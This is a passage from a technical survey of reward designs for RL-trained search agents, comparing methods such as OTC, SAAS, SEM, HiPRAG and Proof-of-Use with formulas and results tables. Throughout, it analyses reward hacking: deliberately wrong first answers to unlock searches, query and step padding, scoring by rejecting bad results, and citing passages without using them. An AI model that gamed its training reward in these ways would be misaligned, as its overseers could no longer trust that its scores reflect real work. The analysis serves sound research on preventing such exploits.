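$$R=\mathrm{EM}\,(1-cN).$$

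Every wrong rollout now scores 0, so a group of wrong answers again gives no signal. With $p_0$ and $p_1$ again as the chances of a correct answer without and with a search, searching has the higher expected reward when $p_1(1-c)>p_0$, or

$$p_1-p_0>c\,p_1.$$

The required gain is now proportional to the chance of success. In the example with an 8% chance, searching has an expected reward of 0.072, so the policy should search. On easier questions, the penalty can still lower accuracy. If the policy is right 85% of the time from memory and 93% after a search, a penalty of 0.1 reduces the expected reward for searching to 0.837. This is less than the 0.85 expected from memory, so the best policy doesn't search.

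Such penalties reduce tool use, as in the maths experiment described earlier, but Yan and colleagues' agent was about five points less accurate with one than without.

### Charging above the fewest calls that worked

A question that needs three searches should not cost more than one that needs none. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *OTC*, therefore compare each correct rollout with the smallest number of calls that has produced a correct answer to the same question. They multiply the answer's reward by a factor that depends on this minimum, $n$, and the rollout's own number of calls, $m$. In the GRPO version, their formula simplifies to

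$$r_{\text{tool}}=\begin{cases}\cos\!\left(\dfrac{\pi m}{2m+4}\right) & \text{if } n=0,\\[2mm] \sin\!\left(\dfrac{\pi m}{m+n}\right) & \text{if } n\ge 1.\end{cases}$$

The constant 4 is the limit on searches in their experiments. A correct rollout earns the following rewards:

| Searches in the rollout | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest so far is 0 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
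| Fewest so far is 1 | – | 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

The PPO version has no group of rollouts to compare, so it uses the first row for every question. Wang, Qian and colleagues multiply the two rewards because, when they added them, the model raised its score by making fewer calls without answering correctly.

They trained Qwen2.5 base models and compared them with their own runs of Search-R1. The table gives simple averages over the seven question sets.

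| Training | Searches, 3B | EM, 3B | Searches, 7B | EM, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 with PPO | 1.72 | 0.292 | 3.68 | 0.383 |
| OTC with PPO | 1.02 | 0.274 | 1.47 | 0.398 |
| OTC with GRPO | 1.33 | 0.370 | 0.87 | 0.361 |

The two PPO rows are the fairest comparison. In them, the smaller model lost a little accuracy and the larger one gained a little, while both searched much less. The GRPO row also changes the algorithm, so the smaller model's large gain there can't be attributed to the penalty. Wang, Qian and colleagues also changed the prompt to tell the model to call tools only when necessary, which may explain some of the drop in searches.

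The largest reduction they report, 73.1%, depends partly on an unusual baseline. Their 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model made 3.68 searches per question, whereas Xu and colleagues' PPO version of Search-R1 made 1.97 and was more accurate. The GRPO version of OTC probably also removed some necessary searches. On Bamboogle, whose questions require several facts, it made 0.78 searches per question, and EM fell from 0.375 to 0.250. The PPO version of OTC made 1.83 searches there and scored 0.391.

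The results in maths are less favourable. With a code interpreter as the tool, OTC reduced calls on the 2024 AIME contest from 2.0 to 0.6, but accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20.0%. In a separate comparison on AIME problems, *AdaTIR* (2026) found that OTC roughly halved the number of calls while accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%. One year's AIME has only 30 problems, so that fall may amount to a single problem. *AdaTIR* instead adjusts the penalty for tool calls to the difficulty of the problem, and reports 44.4% fewer calls and a 6.6-point gain in accuracy on the 2024 contest, or about two problems. A later version of the OTC paper is titled *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*.

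Lan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LightSearcher*, use the same kind of minimum with a different curve. They add a tool reward to a weighted F1 score:

$$r_{\text{tool}}=\begin{cases}e^{-\lambda\max(0,\,m-n)} & \text{if F1 reaches a threshold},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}.\end{cases}$$

A sufficiently correct rollout gets the full tool reward if it makes at most $n$ calls, and each additional call reduces that reward by the same proportion. A wrong rollout gets no tool reward, regardless of how many calls it makes.

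On four multi-hop question sets, LightSearcher made 39.6% fewer searches than ReSearch, with comparable accuracy. The penalty may not account for the whole reduction, because during training Lan and colleagues also put a successful past rollout in the prompt, along with written advice that a language model derived from good and bad rollouts. In a related approach, *R1-Searcher++* (2025) adds a reward based on the group of rollouts to discourage reliance on the retriever.

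A recorded minimum number of searches can fall but never rise, so one lucky guess can leave it permanently too low. Suppose a policy has a 5% chance of guessing an answer correctly. After 20 attempts without a search, the chance of at least one correct guess is 64%. Once a guess succeeds, the reward is calculated as if the question needed no search, even though guessing fails 95% of the time.

### A budget that doesn't move

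Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *CARE-PO* that a minimum taken from the policy's own rollouts drifts as the policy changes. As a baseline, they trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with a conventional efficiency reward, and partway through training it collapsed towards making no calls.

GRPO makes it hard to recover from such a state. If no rollout in a group contains a search, the group provides no evidence that searching would have helped. The advantages may all be zero, or the update may favour the luckier guesses.

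Their alternative fixes a budget for each task before training. A judge model reduces a successful recorded rollout to its essential steps and lists the evidence those steps must find. The number of steps becomes the budget $B$. For a correct rollout, the reward is

$$R=1+0.5\tanh\big(\gamma(1-u)\big),\qquad u=\frac{N+N_{\text{rep}}}{B}+(1-E),$$

where $N$ is the number of calls, $N_{\text{rep}}$ is the number of repeated calls, which therefore count twice, and $E$ is the share of the listed evidence that the rollout found. The factor $\gamma$ sets how steeply the reward falls.

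Suppose the budget is three calls and $\gamma=1$. A rollout that finds all the evidence in two different calls earns 1.16, and one that takes six calls earns 0.62. A correct guess without any calls earns exactly 1, because missing the evidence lowers the reward as much as using the whole budget would. Efficient searching therefore earns more than a correct guess, whereas OTC rewards the guess most.

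A wrong rollout can earn partial credit for the evidence it found, but always less than a correct one. Ye and colleagues also add the recorded rollout to each group. If every new rollout fails without searching, the recorded success raises the group's average reward, so the failures get negative advantages.

They tested three model sizes on GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks that use several tools, with one setting that favours accuracy and one that favours fewer calls for each model. Five of the six combinations beat the untrained model on both accuracy and number of calls, and the sixth matched its accuracy with 58.6% fewer calls. On four multi-hop question sets, the 27- and 4-billion-parameter models kept or improved their accuracy with fewer calls, but the 9-billion-parameter model lost accuracy in both settings. The number of calls stayed well above zero throughout training at all three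 sizes. The method needs a successful recorded rollout for every training task, which makes it considerably more demanding than a plain penalty on calls.

### Charging only when the model can answer unaided

*SAAS* estimates during training whether the model needs to search. For each question, the policy produces one group of rollouts with search disabled and another with search available. The number of correct answers in the two groups determines the charge:

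| Result | Charge on a fully correct rollout |
|---|---|
| At least two correct answers without search | $\alpha N$ |
| No correct answer without search, at least one with it | $\alpha\max(0,N-N_{\min})$ |
| Any other result | None |

$N_{\min}$ is the smallest number of searches among the correct rollouts in the current group with search available. *SAAS* recalculates it for each group, so a lucky guess doesn't affect the penalty permanently. With a hypothetical penalty of $\alpha=0.1$, a correct rollout with three searches scores 0.7 if the model can answer without search, 0.9 if the question requires search and another correct rollout used only two searches, and 1 if the evidence is unclear.

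Training uses F1 as the only reward until performance on held-out questions stops improving, then adds the search penalty. The policy therefore learns to search first and to make fewer searches later.

*SAAS* compares its models with Search-R1 and with StepSearch and HiPRAG, two methods that train the agent with rewards for individual steps. A language-model judge scored the answers on the seven question sets.

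| Method | Searches, 3B | Accuracy, 3B | Searches, 7B | Accuracy, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 1.47 | 41.2% | 1.25 | 42.9% |
| StepSearch | 1.69 | 38.7% | 1.69 | 47.6% |
| HiPRAG | 1.89 | 43.6% | 2.19 | 49.8% |
| SAAS | 1.13 | 45.8% | 0.97 | 48.7% |

These methods differ in more than their penalties, so the training curve is better evidence of the penalty's effect than a comparison between methods. When the smaller model began the second stage, its number of searches fell from about 2.0 to below 1.0, while F1 dipped slightly and then remained stable.

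The larger model still searches more than it needs to. It searched on 45.9% of the questions it could answer from memory, compared with 82.8% for Search-R1. About 6.3% of its searches were redundant, compared with 18.9% for Search-R1.

Penalizing searches from the start, without the first stage, reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 45.8% to 40.9%, with 0.95 searches per question. Classifying the questions only once, with the untrained model, gave an accuracy of 42.8%. The classification goes out of date during training. In one run, the share of questions that the policy could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

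Some of these differences may be noise. Penalizing every search only after three correct answers without search, instead of two, exempts more rollouts from the full penalty and should protect accuracy. Yet accuracy fell to 43.7%, about as low as when one correct answer was enough (43.1%). If a two-point difference can be noise, there is better evidence that delaying the penalty helps than that updating the classification does.

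#### Answering first, then searching

Sha, Cui and Wang (2025), in *SEM*, find out what the model knows by making it answer before it can search. If the first answer, $a_1$, is good enough, the model should stop. If not, it should search and write a second answer, $a_2$. For a properly formatted rollout, the reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}F_1(a_1) & \text{if } a_1 \text{ reaches the threshold and no search follows},\\ 0 & \text{if } a_1 \text{ reaches the threshold and a search follows},\\ F_1(a_2) & \text{if } a_1 \text{ misses the threshold and a valid search follows}.\end{cases}$$

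This is the harshest penalty, since a single search after a correct first answer removes the entire reward. But the policy can avoid it by writing a deliberately wrong first answer, such as "unknown", and then searching. That strategy has an expected reward of $p_1$, compared with $p_0$ for guessing honestly and stopping, so it is better whenever $p_1>p_0$. Searching is better under the same condition when the reward has no search penalty. The results of Sha and colleagues do not show that their models did this.

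They trained the models on a mixture of MuSiQue, whose questions usually need a search, and MMLU, whose exam questions usually don't. Their baseline was ReSearch trained on the same mixture. Each cell below gives the share of questions on which the model searched, followed by EM.

| Question set | ReSearch, 7B | SEM, 7B | ReSearch, 14B | SEM, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.1%, 21.8% | 97.5%, 35.8% | 100%, 33.3% | 98.8%, 40.4% |
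| MuSiQue | 0.1%, 6.1% | 97.4%, 15.6% | 100%, 14.4% | 97.1%, 20.6% |
| MMLU | 0%, 69.8% | 1.8%, 70.9% | 31.4%, 75.2% | 0.1%, 75.6% |
| GSM8K | 0%, 82.6% | 14.6%, 71.8% | 55.2%, 50.4% | 0.8%, 79.4% |

The 14-billion-parameter SEM model nearly stopped searching on MMLU without losing accuracy. However, Sha and colleagues say that ReSearch was prone to exploding gradients on this training mixture, so it is a weak baseline. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the smaller SEM model scored about 11 points below a ReSearch model that never searched.

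The models may also have learned to recognise the type of question rather than the limits of their own knowledge. They searched on nearly every HotpotQA question and almost no MMLU question, and a policy of searching on factual questions and skipping exam questions could produce the same result. A better test would use a single question set and compare how often the models search on questions they can and cannot answer without searching.

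#### A small reward for searching after failure

IKEA, a 2025 method, allows that comparison. Lin and colleagues classify its reward as one for search efficiency. It adds the following term to the score for a correct answer:

$$r=\begin{cases}r_{+}\left(1-\dfrac{N}{N_{\max}}\right) & \text{if the answer is correct},\\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong and } N=0,\\ r_{-} & \text{if it is wrong and } N>0.\end{cases}$$

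With $r_+=0.6$, $r_-=0.05$ and a limit of three searches, a correct answer receives a reward of 1.6 without a search and 1.4 with one. A wrong answer receives 0.05 after a search and 0 without one. When every answer in a group is wrong and only some of the rollouts searched, training therefore favours searching, whereas a flat penalty on searching would favour not searching.

A 3-billion-parameter model trained with this term made 1.07 searches per question, compared with 1.86 without it, and average EM barely changed (48.4% compared with 48.6%). However, on multi-hop questions that the untrained model could not answer from memory, EM fell from 25.6% to 20.1% on HotpotQA and from 25.2% to 20.7% on 2Wiki. On 2Wiki questions that it could answer from memory, EM rose from 53.3% to 59.4%.

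The smaller model also didn't learn to search less on questions it could already answer. It averaged 1.00 searches on NQ questions that the untrained model could answer and 1.02 on those it couldn't, so it seems to have learned to search once whatever the question. A 7-billion-parameter model did search less on the first kind, averaging 0.59 searches compared with 0.89 on the second.

The small reward for searching after failure appears to matter. Without it, the smaller model made 0.89 searches per question, and average EM fell to 43.2%. That average includes a score of 0.21% that is probably 21% entered as a fraction. Correcting it would raise the average to about 45.8%, still below the full method's.

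The mix of training questions also affected how much the model searched. With the full reward, the model averaged 0.49 searches per question when trained only on questions it could already answer, and 1.44 when trained only on questions it couldn't.

### A correctness gate for every behaviour term

Verma extends gating from search charges to the other behaviour terms in his reward. To stop the reward hacking described in the previous section, he multiplied them by a gate that depends on F1:

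$$R=F_1+F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,B,\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $B$ is the reward for grounding minus the penalties for searches, near-duplicate queries and malformed calls. The gate $F_1\sigma(F_1)$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer.

In the previous section's invented example, the plain sum gave 0.50 to a policy with an F1 of 0.45 and 0.62 to a less accurate policy that searched once and copied more from the passages. With the gate, the more accurate policy gets about 0.46 and the other about 0.45. Raising the weight on grounding from 0.3 to 0.5 would put the less accurate policy ahead again. In this example the gate only reduces the reward for the exploit, although Verma says it removes the exploitable region altogether.

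The gate also switches off the penalties when an answer is completely wrong. Ten near-identical searches followed by a wrong answer score 0, the same as one search followed by a wrong answer. This avoids rewarding the model for giving up early, but it can't discourage excessive searching in failed rollouts.

Verma tested the parts of the reward by changing them one at a time:

| Change | Progress of the run | Result |
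|---|---|---|
| F1 only, no behaviour terms | Stopped near step 600 | Search spamming, then collapse |
| Plain sum, no gate | Finished | No collapse, but worse performance |
| Constant gate | Finished | Worst of the changes to the reward's structure |
| No grounding term | Out of memory near step 618 | Grounding appears important |
| No search charge | Paused near step 250 | No conclusion |
| No duplicate charge | Not started | None |

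The F1-only run made many redundant searches without becoming more accurate. Verma attributes the redundant searches to the missing search penalty, but the run lacked all four behaviour terms. The penalty for near-duplicate queries, for example, might have prevented them on its own. A run that removed only the search penalty would have tested his explanation, but he never finished it.

The constant gate's result is also puzzling. Multiplying $B$ by a constant only changes the weights in the plain sum, so it isn't clear why it should do worse. Differences between runs or evaluations may partly explain this. Two evaluations of Verma's main gated agent, each with 500 questions per question set, gave average scores of 30.8% and 23.1%, and he has not resolved the discrepancy.

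#### Whether the gate needs to be smooth

Verma argues that the gate should open gradually, because a hard gate that jumps from 0 to 1 would make updates unstable, while a smooth one keeps the reward differentiable. But policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO don't differentiate the reward. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, their update follows

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\text{rollout})\big].$$

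The reward affects the gradient only through the advantage $A$, which the algorithm treats as a constant. Training works with F1 even though F1 changes in jumps as words are added or removed.

A smooth gate provides graded credit. Suppose two rollouts both have an F1 of 0.5, but one has a behaviour score of +0.2 and the other −0.2. The smooth gate gives them 0.56 and 0.44, so training can favour the better behaviour. A hard gate that opens only for perfect answers gives both 0.50. The smooth gate could therefore help when perfect answers are rare.

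None of Verma's ablations used a hard gate, so they don't show whether a smooth gate improves training. *SAAS* uses a hard gate that penalizes searches only when F1 is exactly 1, and its second stage didn't collapse.

### A gated bonus for searching more

Some agents search too little rather than too much. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LexiHorizon*, train an agent on the live web, where a sensible query can miss the right page because the page uses another name for the same thing. The agent often has to try several wordings, so they reward extra calls, but only if the answer earns some credit:

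$$R_{\text{effort}}=\min(0.005\,N,\ 0.15)\,R_{\text{acc}}.$$

A language-model judge grades each answer as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and $R_{\text{acc}}$ is 0.9 times that grade. A fully correct answer earns 0.9 without any calls, 0.945 with ten, and at most 1.035 with 30 or more. The cap prevents the bonus from reversing the order of the grades. An answer graded 0.75 earns no more than 0.776, which is less than the 0.9 that a fully correct answer earns without the bonus.

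Separate penalties outweigh the bonus from crude padding. Each repetition of content lowers the reward by 0.05, slightly more than the bonus for ten calls on a fully correct answer, and a rollout with an invalid call loses 0.1. A reworded but useless query may escape both penalties. Nong and colleagues normalise rewards by the group's standard deviation, so when every rollout answers an easy question fully correctly, even the small bonus for calls can favour the rollouts with the most calls, up to 30.

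ReZero also rewards more searching, but its retry reward has a weaker safeguard. As Lin and colleagues describe it, each retry adds a smaller reward than the one before, but the model can receive these rewards even when its answer is wrong, as long as the format is valid.

The trained 9-billion-parameter LexiHorizon model scored higher than its starting model on all three benchmarks: 59.8% versus 51.1% on XBench, 35.9% versus 32.0% on WebWalkerQA, and 38.5% versus 36.4% on BrowseComp-ZH. After training, its tool calls failed 2.0% of the time, down from 12.8%, and it wrote 6,124 tokens per rollout, down from 9,947. The drop in tokens makes heavy padding less likely, though token counts are only a rough guide to the number of calls.

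The bonus may have contributed little to these gains. Nong and colleagues also raised the context limit from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, which increased the share of valid answers from 67.0% to 99.9%. They kept only the five most recent tool results in full, which turned a flat reward curve into a rising one. They ran controlled comparisons for these two changes but not for the bonus.

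## Rewards that judge each search

Penalties and bonuses based on the number of searches treat good and useless searches alike. In the Curious rollout from the first section, the second search found the answer and the third was redundant, but a count gives them the same weight. Some designers therefore score each search separately, so that the second can earn a reward and the third nothing or a penalty. Such a process reward can also provide a training signal when every answer in a group is wrong, because some of the failed rollouts will contain better searches than others.

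The effect of scoring each search depends on how training uses the scores. Some methods combine the scores of all the searches into one reward for the rollout. With GRPO, a good search and a bad one in the same rollout then get the same credit. Other methods apply each score to the search that earned it.

### Comparing the passages with a reference

The simplest score checks whether the retrieved passages contain the reference answer. DeSA uses it in a separate first stage of training. Jin, Yoon and colleagues instead added it to the ordinary reward, so a wrong answer in a well-formed rollout earned an extra 0.1 if the retrieved passages contained the correct answer. The table gives average EM over the seven question sets.

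| Model and algorithm | Without retrieval reward | With retrieval reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 0.389 | 0.340 |
| 3B, GRPO | 0.382 | 0.385 |
| 7B, PPO | 0.434 | 0.419 |
| 7B, GRPO | 0.420 | 0.410 |

The retrieval reward produced no consistent gain, and increasing it lowered accuracy further. Jin, Yoon and colleagues conclude that the reward for the final answer already teaches the policy to write good queries. The result is evidence against a simple retrieval bonus, but it is weaker evidence about scoring individual searches, because the policy gets one bonus for the whole rollout, whichever search found the passage. The bonus also goes only to wrong answers, which narrows the difference in reward between wrong and right answers.

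Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *StepSearch*, score each search separately. Every training question comes with the documents that contain the necessary facts. For each of these $n$ documents, the software records the highest similarity $m_i$ that any earlier passage has reached, using a measure of shared words that gives rare words more weight. If the best passage from the new search has similarity $c_i$, the search earns

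$$r_{\text{step}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(c_i-m_i,\,0)-\frac{\text{passages already seen}}{\text{passages returned}}.$$

Suppose a question needs two documents, and the first search reaches a similarity of 0.8 with one and 0.1 with the other, so it scores 0.45. If the second search returns the same three passages, it gains nothing and scores −1. If it raises the similarity with the missing document from 0.1 to 0.7 but one of its three passages is a repeat, it scores 0.30 − 0.33 = −0.03, which is slightly negative even though the search found the missing evidence.

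The first term is hard to exploit by searching more, unlike a fixed bonus per search, which adds up without limit. Each document's highest similarity can't exceed 1, so the gains in a rollout add up to at most 1, no matter how many searches it contains.

StepSearch also rewards queries that share words with search keywords written by GPT-4o. This keyword reward uses the best match among all the queries in a rollout, so further queries can raise it but never lower it, as with the recall reward in the chemistry experiment. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues used the keyword reward without the step scores, the model learned faster at first, but its output became incoherent and the reward collapsed sooner.

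Trained with PPO and all the StepSearch rewards, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 0.294 EM on four multi-hop question sets, and a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.362. When the models were trained with PPO and rewarded only for the answer, the averages were about 0.18 and 0.32. The 7-billion-parameter StepSearch model had a much smaller lead over the published Search-R1 model of the same size, which averaged about 0.35, although Search-R1 was trained on about nine times as many questions.

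It isn't clear which part of the step score helps. Adding only the gain term to the answer reward raised the smaller model's average to 0.298, while adding only the penalty for repeated passages left it at 0.190. For the larger model, the penalty seemed more important. Removing it from the full reward lowered the average to 0.315, compared with 0.340 for removing the gain term. Differences between runs may explain part of this disagreement.

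StepSearch also needs reference documents and keywords for every training question. Wang, Zheng and colleagues built this data from MuSiQue, which, unlike most question sets, already divides its questions into sub-questions.

### Measuring the gain in the right answer's probability

A score can do without reference documents if it uses the policy's own probabilities. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, ask how much more likely the reference answer $a^*$ becomes after a search than it would be after reading random passages:

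$$\mathrm{IG}=\log\pi(a^*\mid\text{real passages})-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\pi(a^*\mid\text{random passages}_j).$$

Each logarithm is averaged over the tokens of the answer. The random passages come from searches for other questions in the same batch, so they are similar in length to the real ones. Comparing the real passages with no passages at all worked worse.

If the average log-probability is −0.4 with the real passages and −2.4 with random ones, the gain is 2.0, meaning the real passages make each answer token about 7.4 times as likely on average. Training multiplies this gain by a weight and adds the result only to the advantage of the tokens in that query.

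Liang and colleagues had to block two ways of exploiting the score. When negative gains counted in full, the model could collapse into never searching, which avoids every penalty, so they multiplied negative gains by 0.1. The model could also increase its reward by padding a query if every token received the full bonus, so they divided the bonus by the query's length.

These corrections have side effects. A policy whose searches are equally likely to have a gain of +1 or −1 receives an average reward of +0.45 before weighting, so training encourages it to search even though its searches don't help on average. Gains between −0.5 and 0.5 count as zero because they mostly reflect what the model already knows, so a redundant search will often receive neither a reward nor a penalty.

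The score also depends on the short summary of the passages that the policy writes after each search, because the comparison replaces the summary together with the passages. If the policy writes the right answer into the summary from memory, the preceding query gets the credit.

A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 0.430 EM over the seven question sets. MR-Search, the strongest competitor that rewards whole rollouts, scored 0.414, and GiGPO, which compares steps taken from the same state in different rollouts, scored 0.421. The gains are modest, but each training step takes only about 6.4% longer because the model scores a short reference answer instead of generating new text. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a related score that combines how new the retrieved information is with how effective it is.

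### Asking another model whether the search was necessary

Neither of these scores directly measures whether the policy needed to search. *HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses judges to assess this. Some of its researchers had earlier worked on β-GRPO, which used the policy's confidence in its queries. *HiPRAG* requires the policy to divide its reasoning into marked steps, each with or without a search.

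For each step with a search, the software gives the policy the query as a separate question, without any search results. The search counts as over-search if GPT-4.1 mini judges the policy's answer equivalent to the original step's conclusion, even if both are wrong, as in the removal test described earlier. GPT-5 mini checks the facts and logic of each step without a search, and an error counts as under-search.

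A wrong answer earns 0.2 if the rollout is well formed and 0 otherwise. A correct, well-formed rollout earns

$$R=1+0.4\,\frac{N_{\text{good}}}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of steps and $N_{\text{good}}$ the number that are neither over-search nor under-search. The correctness gate prevents a policy from earning the bonus with tidy steps and a wrong answer.

The policy could still exploit the ratio by adding steps. A correct rollout with two steps, one of them a redundant search, earns 1.2. Adding two trivially true steps that don't search raises the reward to 1.3, even though the redundant search is still there. Wu, Zhang and colleagues don't describe such padding, but a designer using a ratio should check for it.

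The table compares training with and without the bonus. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer, which is more lenient than exact match.

| Qwen2.5 model, algorithm and bonus | Accuracy | Over-search | Under-search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GRPO, no bonus | 61.2% | 5.2% | 43.3% |
| 7B, GRPO, full bonus | 67.2% | 2.3% | 32.6% |
| 7B, PPO, no bonus | 53.3% | 7.6% | 33.9% |
| 7B, PPO, full bonus | 64.5% | 6.2% | 29.0% |
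| 3B, PPO, no bonus | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| 3B, PPO, full bonus | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |
| 3B, PPO, over-search part only | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| 3B, PPO, under-search part only | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |

In a like-for-like comparison, HiPRAG reduces over-search from 5.2% to 2.3%. Its headline result is a larger fall, from more than 27% to 2.3%, but the 27% comes from an earlier study that measured earlier agents with a different test.

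Most of the accuracy gain seems to come from discouraging mistakes in steps without a search. With only that part of the bonus, the smaller model's accuracy was 63.3%, almost as high as with the full bonus. When the bonus discouraged only over-search, the model became less likely to search, and its accuracy was slightly lower than without any bonus.

The evidence is mixed on whether HiPRAG reduces the number of searches. Wu and colleagues report 1.75 searches per question for their 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 2.45 for Search-R1. But *SAAS* reports that HiPRAG searched more than Search-R1 at both model sizes. Training HiPRAG also takes a lot of computation, because one of the two judges has to check every step of every rollout.

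#### Training the policy to judge its own results

*ReSeek* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a smaller outside model to teach the policy to judge whether its search results are useful. The policy writes "Yes" or "No" after each search, and the prompt requires another search after every "No".

During training, a reranker (a model that scores how relevant one text is to another) compares the results with the reference answer. Results that score above 0.7 count as useful. The policy earns 0.3 when its verdict agrees with the reranker's. It loses 0.6 for accepting useless results and 0.3 for rejecting useful ones. It earns 1 for a correct final answer.

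A policy that has learned to recognise useless results can exploit this reward by sending bad queries and earning 0.3 each time it correctly rejects the results. Four such searches would earn 1.2 before any discounting, more than a correct answer earns. Accuracy figures can't show whether the trained models did this.

ReSeek averaged 0.423 EM over the seven standard question sets with a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.348 with a 3-billion-parameter one. The Search-R1 baselines in the same paper averaged 0.385 and 0.325, but these scores are identical to those Jin, Yoon and colleagues report for PPO, whereas ReSeek uses GRPO. The GRPO versions of the same models, trained on the answer alone, averaged 0.396 and 0.336. Against these, ReSeek's gain falls from 3.7 to 2.7 points for the larger model and from 2.3 to 1.2 points for the smaller one.

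The larger model improved by 7 points over its published baseline on the three general question sets, but by only about one point on the four multi-hop sets. The reranker's labels may explain the difference. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the agent needs the birth date of the creator of the show *Saddle Rash*. The first search finds his name, Loren Bouchard, but no date. That search is essential, but a reranker that compares its results with the date may label them useless. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the signal weakens when evidence is only indirectly related to the answer.

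They also tested the models on FictionalHot, a set of 5,116 questions about invented people and things, which a model can't answer from memory. The larger ReSeek model answered 6.1% of the questions correctly and Search-R1 answered 3.4%. ReSeek's score was about 1.8 times as high, but both agents failed on more than 90% of the questions.

### Judging searches triggered by a cue

A policy can also learn to search in response to something in the prompt that is unrelated to the question. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this behaviour in *Spurious Tool Use*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with access to a search engine and a Python interpreter, on 500 NQ questions, which usually benefit from a search, and 500 difficult DeepMath problems, which usually benefit from Python.

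In each run, the researchers attached an irrelevant cue to all the questions of one kind. The cues for the NQ questions included a source tag that looked like an entry in a web index, the word "REFERENCE" in brackets, and an instruction to put the answer between tags. They then tested the model on maths problems with and without the cue.

The source tag had the largest effect. On GSM8K, the rate of search calls was 0.9% without the tag and 40.1% with it. Accuracy hardly changed (84.4% and 83.0%), so a reward for correct answers would barely penalize the extra searches.

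Yang and colleagues then repeated the training with GPT-5 Nano as a judge. For each tool call, the judge received the question, the tool and the input, and classified the call as necessary or unnecessary. Each call judged unnecessary incurred a penalty of 0.5. The table shows search rates and accuracy on maths problems with the cue present.

| Cue and test set | Searches, no judge | Searches, judge | Accuracy, no judge | Accuracy, judge |
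|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source tag, DeepMath | 22.6% | 0.0% | 53.4% | 55.2% |
| Source tag, GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.2% | 83.0% | 92.8% |
| Answer tags, DeepMath | 23.4% | 0.0% | 48.8% | 55.2% |
| Answer tags, GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.3% | 81.6% | 91.8% |
| "REFERENCE", DeepMath | 9.5% | 0.2% | 56.4% | 58.6% |
| "REFERENCE", GSM8K | 21.3% | 0.1% | 86.4% | 92.0% |

The judge removed almost all the needless searches, and accuracy was higher in every row. Yang and colleagues say that accuracy matched or exceeded that of a model trained without cues. This is true in most cases, but with the source tag on DeepMath, the model trained without cues scored 59.0% and the one trained with the judge scored 55.2%.

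#### Why only one tool was affected

When Yang and colleagues gave the maths problems cues that suggested code, such as a Python notebook header, the model showed no comparable increase in needless Python calls on factual questions. They attribute the difference to how well the model had learned each tool. Over 30 training steps, its accuracy on held-out NQ questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on DeepMath stayed between 45% and 50%.

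This fits the way GRPO assigns credit. When searching leads to correct answers, training makes a search more likely given the whole prompt, including the cue. Without a similar link between Python calls and success, training doesn't make those calls more likely, so the model doesn't learn to associate them with the cue.

The meaning of the cue also mattered. When the researchers swapped the cues, attaching the code cues to the NQ questions, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points. They also varied how consistently the answer-tag cue appeared with search questions. The cue still raised searches on DeepMath by 11.7 points when 80% of the questions with the cue were search questions, but it had no effect at 70%.

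The explanation based on learning is plausible, but it rests on one tool that the model learned to use well and one that it didn't. Each condition also had only one training run, so the exact threshold between 70% and 80% may not hold elsewhere.

#### What the judge might also suppress

The judge's instructions define a tool as necessary only if a "competent model" couldn't answer correctly without it. A large model may know facts that a 7-billion-parameter model doesn't. A judge that follows the definition literally could therefore penalize the smaller model for searches it needs.

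The penalty is also large. A correct answer earns 0.5 after one unnecessary call and 0 after two, the same as a wrong answer with no unnecessary calls. If the judge makes mistakes on factual questions, the reward strongly favours guessing over searching. Yang and colleagues report the judge's effect only on maths problems, where a web search is almost never useful, so their results don't show whether the policy still searched when it should.

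### Checking whether the policy uses what it finds

A policy can make a necessary, well-written search and still ignore the results. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines *tool-call hacking* as earning a high reward through valid calls and correct answers while the reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools returned. The ritual search for "architecture" in the second section is an example.

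Their method gives every retrieved passage an identifier. After each tool call, the policy must state whether the results helped and, if they did, cite the passages it used. Three scores then determine the reward:

- The citation score is +1 for a step with a valid format, existing identifiers and citations that fit the verdict, and −1 otherwise. The rollout gets the average over its steps.
- The sensitivity score tests one randomly chosen step with valid citations. If the policy said the results helped, the software replaces the cited passages with text on another topic and measures how far the probability of "yes" falls. A drop from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7. If the policy said the results didn't help, the software inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards a rise in that probability.
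- The answer score combines correctness with support, meaning how well the cited passages back up the answer according to GPT-4o-mini. Support has more weight early in training, and correctness gains weight as the policy becomes more accurate.

The reward is the average of the three scores, or −1 if the overall format is invalid. Altering the passages is a stronger check than looking for citations, because a policy can cite a passage without using it. But the test measures whether the verdict changes, not whether the final answer does, so a policy could learn to recognise relevant passages and still answer from memory. The support score is meant to prevent this, though it has the same weakness as Verma's grounding term.

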